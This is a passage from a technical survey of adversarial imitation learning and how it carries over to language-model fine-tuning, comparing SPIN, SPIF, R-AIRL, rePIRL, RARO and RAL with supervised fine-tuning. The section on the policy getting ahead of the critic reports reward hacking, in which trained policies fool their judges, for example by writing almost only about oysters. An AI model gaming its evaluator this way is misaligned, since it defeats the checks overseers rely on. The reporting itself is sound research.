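Chirra and colleagues' search, published in October 2025, optimised the reward formula on a single game, a simplified Space Invaders, without fixing episode length. AIRL's reward and log D both did poorly on the two other Atari-style games. The researchers attribute this to the rewards being mostly negative, which encourages the agent to end the game. DAIL's reward stays between 0 and 1. A second search on Space Invaders found similar S-shaped formulas, and a search on another game also ranked DAIL's formula among its top five.

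These repeated searches make the shape less likely to be an accident, but they do not show that it suits tasks the learner should finish quickly. Staying alive usually raises the score in these games, and the researchers gave their robot tasks a fixed length. DAIL still gives a reward of 0.25 per step at D = 1/2, so without an absorbing state it should favour idling, as GAIL does.

### An expert the learner cannot match

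A good reward class cannot help if the expert does something the learner cannot. Christiano's example in *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* is a video game in which the human expert sometimes collects a star and the learner never can. Suppose the expert averages a score of 0.8 and collects 0.5 stars per game on average, while the learner can reach any score from 0 to 0.8.

Suppose first that the reward player may choose any weights of length at most 1. If it puts positive weight on the score, the learner scores 0.8 and closes that part of the gap. If it puts negative weight on the score, the learner scores 0 and gains on the expert. The optimal reward therefore counts only stars, which gives the expert a lead of 0.5 whatever the learner does. Every policy is a best response to this reward, so a planner that trains a new policy on it may return one that scores no points. If the learner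 could get an occasional star by giving up points, the planner would give them up.

The order of play still affects the resulting policy. A learner that commits first and minimises its worst shortfall has an incentive to score, but the strength of that incentive depends on the reward class.

| Learner's score | Worst shortfall, weights of length at most 1 | Worst shortfall, non-negative weights that sum to 1 |
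|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| 0.3 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

In the middle column, only a score of 0.8 is optimal. In the last column, the missing stars determine the worst case once the score reaches 0.3, so raising the score from 0.3 to 0.8 doesn't improve the learner's worst case.

A richer reward class can make matters worse. In Christiano's post *Against mimicry*, a person stacks blocks in three seconds on 95% of attempts and knocks them over on the rest. A robot needs ten seconds to stack them but can knock them over just as the person does. A discriminator with access to the timing can identify every slow success as the robot's. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is 1.39 if the robot always stacks slowly and 1.19 if it always fails, and no mixture of the two does better than always failing, so the closest imitation never stacks the blocks. If the only feature were whether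 the blocks were stacked, the robot could easily match the person.

Orsini and colleagues found a milder form of this problem with human demonstrations. The people opening the door or hammering the nail could stop when they judged the task complete, but the learner's episodes always lasted 200 steps. Some demonstrations were longer than that, so an exact match may have been impossible. The discriminator worked better on these tasks without the actions as input, although the actions helped on most tasks with trained experts. The researchers suspect that the learner had to make similar movements at a different speed. They also found that the GAIL reward worked better than AIRL's with human demonstrations, perhaps because the Jensen–Shannon divergence limits the penalty for any mismatch. They caution against general conclusions because they had only two such tasks.

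#### Changing the expert instead

Christiano proposes that the expert should avoid what the learner cannot copy. In the star game, the human player looks at what the classifier has learned, stops collecting stars and records new demonstrations. If skipping the stars does not affect the score, the expert's averages become 0.8 and 0, and the learner can match them exactly. In the other example, the person would stack the blocks slowly.

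*Mimicry and meeting halfway* turns this into a game with three participants. The expert and the learner cooperate by trying to look like each other, though the expert must always complete the task, and an evaluator tries to tell them apart.

The main drawback is that the learner can acquire only behaviour that it and the expert can both produce without the evaluator telling them apart. If the expert can only walk and the learner can only crawl, they share no way of moving, although each can move alone. In the star game, the learner loses nothing it could have had, but the demonstrations no longer show the expert at its best. The expert also has to understand the evaluator well enough to avoid the cues it uses, which is easy when the evaluator has two weights and much harder when it is a neural network. Christiano suggests that transparent models, detailed feedback or explanations could help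 the expert do this, and acknowledges that the procedure requires a lot of human labour. Neither post tests the proposal experimentally.

### Telling the faults apart

The discriminator's accuracy on the training data is not enough to identify the fault. Accuracy near 50% can mean that the learner matches the expert or that the discriminator is too simple to see the difference. Accuracy near 100% is normal early in training, but later it can also occur because the discriminator has memorised the demonstrations or relies on an irrelevant cue, or because the learner cannot match the expert.

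Żołna and colleagues kept 25 demonstrations out of training to test for memorisation. The strengthened GAIL's discriminator eventually scored the training demonstrations close to 1 and the held-out ones below 0.5, as if the learner had produced them. TRAIL's discriminator scored both sets similarly. This test cannot detect reliance on a cue that all demonstrations share, such as the colour of the gripper, because the held-out demonstrations contain it too. A second test on the early frames of new episodes can reveal such reliance, since a sound discriminator should do no better than chance there.

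| Fault, late in training | Accuracy on training data | New demonstrations | Early frames of new episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminator too simple | Near 50% | Scored like the old ones | Near chance |
| Memorised demonstrations | High | Scored as the learner's | Near chance |
| Irrelevant cue shared by all demonstrations | High | Scored as the expert's | Above chance |
| Expert the learner cannot match | High | Scored as the expert's | Near chance |

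One can check for the problem in the first row by training a larger classifier on the final policy's data and part of the new demonstrations, then testing it on the remaining demonstrations and fresh episodes of the policy. If it easily distinguishes the demonstrations from the policy's episodes, the original reward class was too small. The problem in the last row looks the same as insufficient training. If progress has stopped, removing a suspected input from the discriminator, as Orsini and colleagues did with the actions, can show whether that input was responsible.

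The table omits rewards that favor longer or shorter episodes because they can occur at any discriminator accuracy. Episodes much longer or shorter than the demonstrations are signs of such a reward. A run with D fixed at 1/2, like the one on Hopper, measures how much of the return comes from the reward formula alone.

An agent can earn a moderately good return even when its discriminator is broken. Żołna and colleagues trained agents with a reward of 1 on every expert frame and 0 on every frame of their own, as a discriminator would assign if it relied entirely on an irrelevant cue. The agents could still learn from the demonstrations stored among their training data. They reached about half of TRAIL's return on the simple lifting task, but learned almost nothing when the extra blocks were present.

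## The same game with language models

A simulator has been the most expensive part of the game so far, and it almost disappears when the learner writes text. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The state is the prompt plus everything written so far, an action is the next token, and the transition only appends that token. The policy is the model itself. It gives an answer y to a prompt x the probability

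π(y|x) = Πⱼ π(yⱼ | x, y₁…yⱼ₋₁).

The expert is a set of reference answers, written by people or by a stronger model. The reward player is a language model that scores answers, usually called a critic or judge. If r(x,y) is the score of a whole answer, the payoff is

U(π,r) = Eₓ[ E_expert r(x,y) − E_learner r(x,y) ].

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) describes this environment as deterministic and tree-shaped. Each state contains the whole path that led to it, so two routes never cross, and the learner cannot mix them up as the driver did at junction J. The learner can also start from any point in a reference answer, a reset that is often impractical for a physical robot. Although the dynamics are known, the policy player still needs reinforcement learning, because choosing a token is a discrete step and the critic's gradient cannot pass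 through it.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the standard way to train on reference answers, makes those answers as probable as possible. This is behavioural cloning with the log loss. SFT needs no critic and no samples from the learner, so a game is worth the extra computation only if it gives better results than SFT.

### Self-play fine-tuning

Chen, Deng and colleagues introduced self-play fine-tuning (SPIN) in 2024. The model competes with its own previous version, π_k, in rounds:

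1. π_k answers every prompt in the dataset.
2. The reward player looks for a reward that ranks the reference answers above π_k's answers.
3. The policy player maximises that reward minus β times the KL divergence from π_k.

Step 3 has an exact solution, π(y|x) = π_k(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β log( π(y|x) / π_k(y|x) ) + β log Z(x).

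The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when SPIN compares two answers. SPIN therefore drops the term and trains no separate critic. It adjusts π to minimise the average of log(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the reward of the reference answer minus the reward of π_k's answer.

Suppose β = 1 and π_k gives the reference answer probability 0.2 and its own answer 0.5. If the new model changes these to 0.4 and 0.25, the two rewards are 0.69 and −0.69, so d is 1.39 and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.22.

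Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator*, analyse SPIN as adversarial imitation in which the language model supplies both the policy and the reward. Their main criticism is that nothing limits the reward. The model can always reduce the loss further by making π_k's answer less probable, even when that answer is as good as the reference. In their runs, SPIN's gradients collapsed from an initial size of about 10,000 to about 0.0001.

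Their alternative, SPIF, subtracts LS-IQ's penalty on squared rewards, weighting the reference answers and the model's own answers equally. The best reward is then (2D − 1)/c, where D is a perfect discriminator and a larger c means a stronger penalty, so the reward stays between −1/c and 1/c, as in LS-IQ. In practice, SPIF fits β log(π/π_k) to 1/c on reference answers and to −1/c on the model's own. A further term keeps π close to π_k.

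Li and colleagues prove that after K rounds the duality gap of the averaged players is at most of order R²/√K, where R is the largest allowed reward. This is a reason to bound the reward, although part of the benefit is a change of units, since halving every reward also halves the payoff. The proof assumes that the reward and policy classes contain the true reward and the expert. It also applies to the players averaged over all rounds, while users deploy the model from the last round.

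They trained three models on 50,000 chat examples. The table averages their scores on four multiple-choice benchmarks, after three rounds for the self-play methods.

| Model | Before training | SFT | SPIN | SPIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 63.2 | 64.9 | 64.8 | 66.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 63.2 | 64.3 | 64.5 | 65.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 72.9 | 73.3 | 73.4 | 74.0 |

SPIN did no better than SFT on average, and SPIF gained between 0.7 and 1.8 points over SFT. The game optimises how closely a model's chat answers resemble the references, which multiple-choice scores do not measure.

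### Critics that read the reasoning

A reasoning model writes a trace of intermediate steps before its answer. Developers usually train such models with a checker, a program that tests whether the final answer is correct. Many tasks have no checker but have plenty of good answers, and a critic trained on those answers could take the checker's place.

In *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) start from expert traces. Their method, R-AIRL, trains a critic that takes the prompt and the trace up to a given token and outputs a probability D that the reasoning is good. The reward is AIRL's log D − log(1 − D). The critic can score the last token only (sparse), every 15th token (interval) or every token (dense).

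R-AIRL updates the policy with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each prompt, the policy writes several traces, and GRPO makes those that score above the group's average more probable and the rest less probable. R-AIRL averages the critic's scores over each trace and applies the same adjustment to every token in it, so even with a dense critic, the update doesn't target particular steps.

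Fanconi and colleagues train the critic to separate good traces from bad ones, not simply expert from learner. They count a learner's trace as good if its final answer matches the expert's, and they add expert traces with deliberate errors to the bad examples. This makes writing style a less useful cue. It also uses the expert's answer as an answer key, so on arithmetic problems the method comes close to having a checker.

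The experiments compared R-AIRL with SFT, using the same expert traces for both, on school arithmetic (GSM8K), questions from many academic fields (MMLU-Pro) and medical questions (MedReason). Each cell gives the percentage correct for SFT and then for R-AIRL with the sparse reward.

| Model | GSM8K | MMLU-Pro | MedReason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.1 / 85.8 | 48.1 / 48.5 | 65.4 / 67.1 |
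| Llama3.1-8B | 66.6 / 80.6 | 47.2 / 43.3 | 79.5 / 77.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 76.6 / 90.4 | 53.9 / 55.6 | 67.4 / 68.9 |

R-AIRL won seven of the nine comparisons, but only its gains on arithmetic are large compared with the margins of error, which are about two points. After training, using the critic to select the trace it scored highest out of 16 raised accuracy in 26 of 27 settings, by up to 17.4 points.

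Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *rePIRL*, also train a critic that scores each token, but derive it from maximum likelihood. If the expert writes a trace τ with probability proportional to exp(r(τ)), fitting r requires the sum of exp(r) over every possible text. rePIRL estimates that sum from the learner's own traces, each with the weight

w = exp(r(τ)) / π(τ).

The transitions drop out of this formula. If two sampled traces have the same reward but the policy was only a quarter as likely to write one of them, that trace gets four times the weight, which corrects for how rarely such traces appear. The policy update is RLOO, which compares each trace's reward with the average reward of the other traces for the same prompt.

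Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced the expert data, four traces for each of 7,000 maths and 7,000 coding problems. In the main experiments, rePIRL also used a checker. The policy's reward was the checker's result plus 0.05 or 0.1 times the critic's score, and the policy's traces that the checker marked correct were added to the expert examples used to train the critic. The table gives average accuracy on five maths and two coding benchmarks.

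| Method | 3B model, maths | 3B, coding | 4B model, maths | 4B, coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 28.4 | 22.5 | 30.5 | 34.0 |
| Cloning | 20.6 | 21.4 | 25.7 | 31.5 |
| Checker only (RLOO) | 31.7 | 24.1 | 38.4 | 35.5 |
| Cloning, then checker | 25.7 | 21.6 | 34.7 | 35.3 |
| rePIRL | 33.5 | 27.7 | 41.6 | 39.8 |

The critic adds between 1.8 and 4.3 points to what the checker achieves alone. Cloning made both models worse, so beating it means little here. In a separate run, the closest to the checker-free setting, Wu and colleagues removed the checker from the policy's reward, and the 3B model still improved by 13.6 points on the Math-500 benchmark.

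### Critics that read only the answer

Most reference answers come without a trace. Maximum likelihood then has to add up the probability of the answer over every trace z that could have led to it:

π(y|x) = Σ_z π(y,z|x).

*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) uses the game to avoid this sum. As in maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning, computing the likelihood's gradient requires only the expert's answers and the answers of the policy that best responds to the current reward. A critic can compare the two sets of answers without using the traces, and reinforcement learning approximates the best-response policy.

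RARO gives the critic a question with two answers, one from the expert and one from the policy. The critic reasons in text, then labels one answer as the expert's or declares a tie. One language model plays both roles, and GRPO trains it in both.

| Critic's verdict | Critic's reward | Policy's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the expert's answer | 1 | 0 |
| Picks the policy's answer | 0 | 1 |
| Tie | 0.55 | 0.6 |

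With the maths reward settings, the critic does best to declare a tie whenever it is less than 55% sure. A policy that matches the expert then receives a steady 0.6, whereas with a guessing critic it would receive 0 or 1 at random. However, the rewards add up to 1.15 after a tie and to 1 otherwise, so the game is no longer zero-sum and the minimax results do not apply to it directly.

Cai and colleagues tested RARO on Countdown puzzles (combine four numbers to make 24), DeepMath's general maths problems, and poems from the Poetry Foundation. The first two rows give accuracy, and the last gives how often GPT-5 preferred the model's poem to the original. "Best alternative" is the best of three other methods that don't use a checker: SFT on reasoning that the untrained model generated for the expert's answers, preference training that favours the expert's answer, and training that rewards reasoning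 traces for making the expert's answer more probable.

| Task and model | Before training | SFT | Best alternative | RARO | Checker as reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5B | 2.0 | 40.7 | 40.4 | 54.4 | 57.7 |
| DeepMath, 7B | 44.2 | 42.3 | 49.3 | 57.5 | 66.2 |
| Poetry, 7B | 1.2 | 5.9 | 5.1 | 25.0 | — |

The SFT model had learned to answer without reasoning, and its Countdown accuracy was 40.7% regardless of its token limit. RARO's accuracy rose from 33.1% with 256 tokens to 61.3% with 4,096, so much of its lead could come from reasoning before answering.

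*Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues, 2026) returns to a design closer to GAIL, called reinforced adversarial learning (RAL). A separate judge reads the task and one answer, but not the reasoning, and outputs a single token, A for "reference" or B for "generated". The policy's reward is D itself, the probability the judge gives to A. Ordinary supervised learning trains the judge, and GRPO trains the policy, with a penalty for moving far from the initial model. With a perfect judge, this reward differs from SPIF's only by a scale factor and a constant, and GRPO removes both by subtracting each group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation.

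Three of the tasks have a checker, which Bou and colleagues used only for evaluation and for the baselines. The figures are percentages.

| Task and policy size | Checker as reward | SFT | RAL, judge the policy's size | RAL, largest judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-digit multiplication, 0.6B | 93.8 | 0.5 | 86.1 | 94.9 (4B) |
| Countdown as a coding task, 1.7B | 85.8 | 44.9 | 71.8 | 87.8 (32B) |
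| Molecule's formula from its structure, 8B | 67.9 | 94.5 | 77.3 | 81.6 (32B) |

RAL with a large judge matched or beat the checker on all three tasks, though it also trained for longer. Bou and colleagues suggest that graded scores helped on the chemistry task, where the policy began with low accuracy. If every answer in a group is wrong, a checker gives them all the same reward and the policy learns nothing from GRPO, but a judge can still give a higher score to the answer closest to correct.

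Two details weaken the comparison with other methods. The SFT models had to answer without thinking first, so the 0.5% is the accuracy of a very small model multiplying without intermediate steps. For multiplication and Countdown, the judge's prompt described what makes an answer correct, so the judge did not have to infer the criterion from examples.

In the last task, which had no checker, a 32B policy wrote the abstract of a grant proposal to the US National Institutes of Health from its title. A 235B model served as the judge during training. Evaluators saw a real and a generated abstract and tried to pick the generated one. Biomedical researchers picked wrongly 55% of the time for RAL, 44% for the same model before training and 37% for the best of three frontier models. Five language-model evaluators picked wrongly less often, 35% of the time for RAL and 4% for SFT. RAL's lead over the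 frontier models is unsurprising, since it had trained on thousands of real abstracts and they had only the title and a prompt. Its lead over SFT is more informative because SFT had the same real abstracts to train on.

### When the policy gets ahead of the critic

A critic that never learns is the easiest to exploit. Bou and colleagues trained a policy to write research abstracts against a frozen judge, Claude Haiku 4.5. They gave the judge a real abstract alongside each generated one and specified in its prompt that the real ones were biomedical. The policy's reward rose steadily, but by the end 125 of 128 generated abstracts were about microplastics in Pacific oysters.

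When the critic is trained alongside the policy, each keeps adapting to the other. In the grant experiment, the judge's accuracy on new abstracts repeatedly fell as the policy found a feature that fooled the judge, then recovered as the judge learned to recognise it. The policy can also return to earlier features once the critic has forgotten them, which is the cycling seen in the one-state game. When Cai and colleagues trained RARO without a store of past answers, the critic's reward began to swing widely after about 300 steps, and the critic eventually labelled every pair a tie.

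Both groups therefore keep a replay buffer. Half of RARO's critic examples come from past rounds, so the critic responds to a mixture of old and new policies, much as the reward player does in the projection algorithm. The table shows how removing each part of RARO affected a 1.5B model's accuracy on DeepMath.

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full method | 41.3 |
| Separate models for policy and critic | 39.4 |
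| No tie option | 38.6 |
| Critic sees one answer at a time | 36.9 |
| Critic does not reason | 35.9 |
| No replay buffer | 35.4 |

Each figure has a standard deviation of about 1.9, so the first two changes may be noise. The buffer did not make training smooth on every task, as both players' rewards still oscillated on poetry.

RAL slows the judge's training as well. After a warm-up, the judge skips updates while its recent accuracy is above a threshold (75% on most tasks), up to a maximum number in a row. In the grant experiment, a second copy of the judge, whose weights gradually followed the trained copy's, computed the rewards so that they never changed abruptly.

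A more detailed reward gives the policy more to exploit. Qwen2.5-7B scored 38.4% on GSM8K with R-AIRL's dense reward and 85.8% with the sparse one. Fanconi and colleagues attribute the instability to the critic's mistakes on individual tokens. On MMLU-Pro, they found that the learned reward could rise, or the critic's accuracy could fall towards 50%, without lasting gains in correct answers.

### What happens to diversity

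SFT is a form of cloning that minimises the forward KL, so in theory it should cover everything the expert writes. The game can lose variety, as the oyster abstracts show, but a judge that keeps learning lowers the reward for any topic the policy overuses. When Bou and colleagues replaced the frozen judge with a trained one, almost all abstracts became biomedical, although the policy's prompt never mentioned the field. Diversity, which they measured as the average distance between abstracts in an embedding space, fell at first and then returned to about its starting level. That distance measures how spread out the topics are, but not whether they occur in the same proportions as in the references.

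The evidence is less encouraging on maths problems, where Wu and colleagues report that rePIRL reduced the policy's entropy, the randomness of its token choices, from 0.80 to 0.11. Training with the checker alone reduced it to 0.12, so the critic made little difference. A method that rewards the model's own confidence reduced it further, to 0.028.

### Why a game should beat supervised fine-tuning

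In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025), Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues ask why learning a reward and then optimising it can beat maximum likelihood on the same data. The learner's own samples add no information about what people want, and compressing the data into a reward can only lose information. They study preference data, where people choose the better of two answers, but the argument also applies to demonstrations.

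Suppose the reward class contains only the rewards β log(π/π_ref), the form used in SPIN, for every policy π in the policy class, where π_ref is the starting model. With a KL penalty of weight β towards π_ref, the best response to each reward is the corresponding π. Choosing the reward whose best response makes the reference answers most probable is then the same as choosing the policy that makes them most probable, which is SFT. Any advantage of the game over SFT must come from a difference between the two classes, from knowledge outside the data, or from how well each method can optimise its objective.

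Swamy and colleagues favour an explanation based on the classes of rewards and policies. For many tasks, recognising a good answer is simpler than producing one, so the data are enough to learn a simple reward but not a complicated policy. Reinforcement learning then only has to search among policies that are optimal for simple rewards. In their summarisation experiments, online training beat offline training on the same data, but the advantage disappeared when the summaries were only two words long, which made writing one about as easy as judging it.

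The chemistry task fits this account. Checking a molecule's formula requires counting the atoms, which is also how one produces the formula, and SFT beat RAL by 13 points there. DeepMath also seems to fit, even though Cai and colleagues say that verifying an answer often means solving the problem from scratch. RARO's critic is given the expert's answer, and comparing two answers is much easier than solving the problem. RARO beat SFT by 15 points on DeepMath with the 7B model.

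The argument about lost information leaves out another source of information, the judge's own training. A pretrained judge has already learned some arithmetic and chemistry, and RAL's results improved with the judge's size on all three tasks with a checker. With a 32B judge and a 1.7B policy, some of the gain may come from transferring the larger model's knowledge to the smaller one. Such transfer cannot be the whole explanation, because RAL also beat SFT on multiplication and Countdown with a judge no larger than the policy.

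Optimisation error may also matter. Zeng and colleagues note that the strong guarantees for cloning with the log loss assume exact minimisation, which neural networks do not achieve. They know of no study of how the remaining error affects performance. They also cite work in which inverse reinforcement learning on a fixed set of answers, with no new samples from the learner, kept more diversity than SFT while performing well. If that result holds, some of the benefit comes from learning a reward rather than from training on new samples.

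The published comparisons with SFT do not show which explanation is right. Models trained with RARO and RAL could reason before answering, unlike their SFT baselines, and rePIRL's main results depend on a checker. R-AIRL comes closest to a like-for-like comparison because its SFT baseline was trained on the same expert traces. R-AIRL's clear gains were all on GSM8K, where matching the expert's final answer is nearly the same as being correct.
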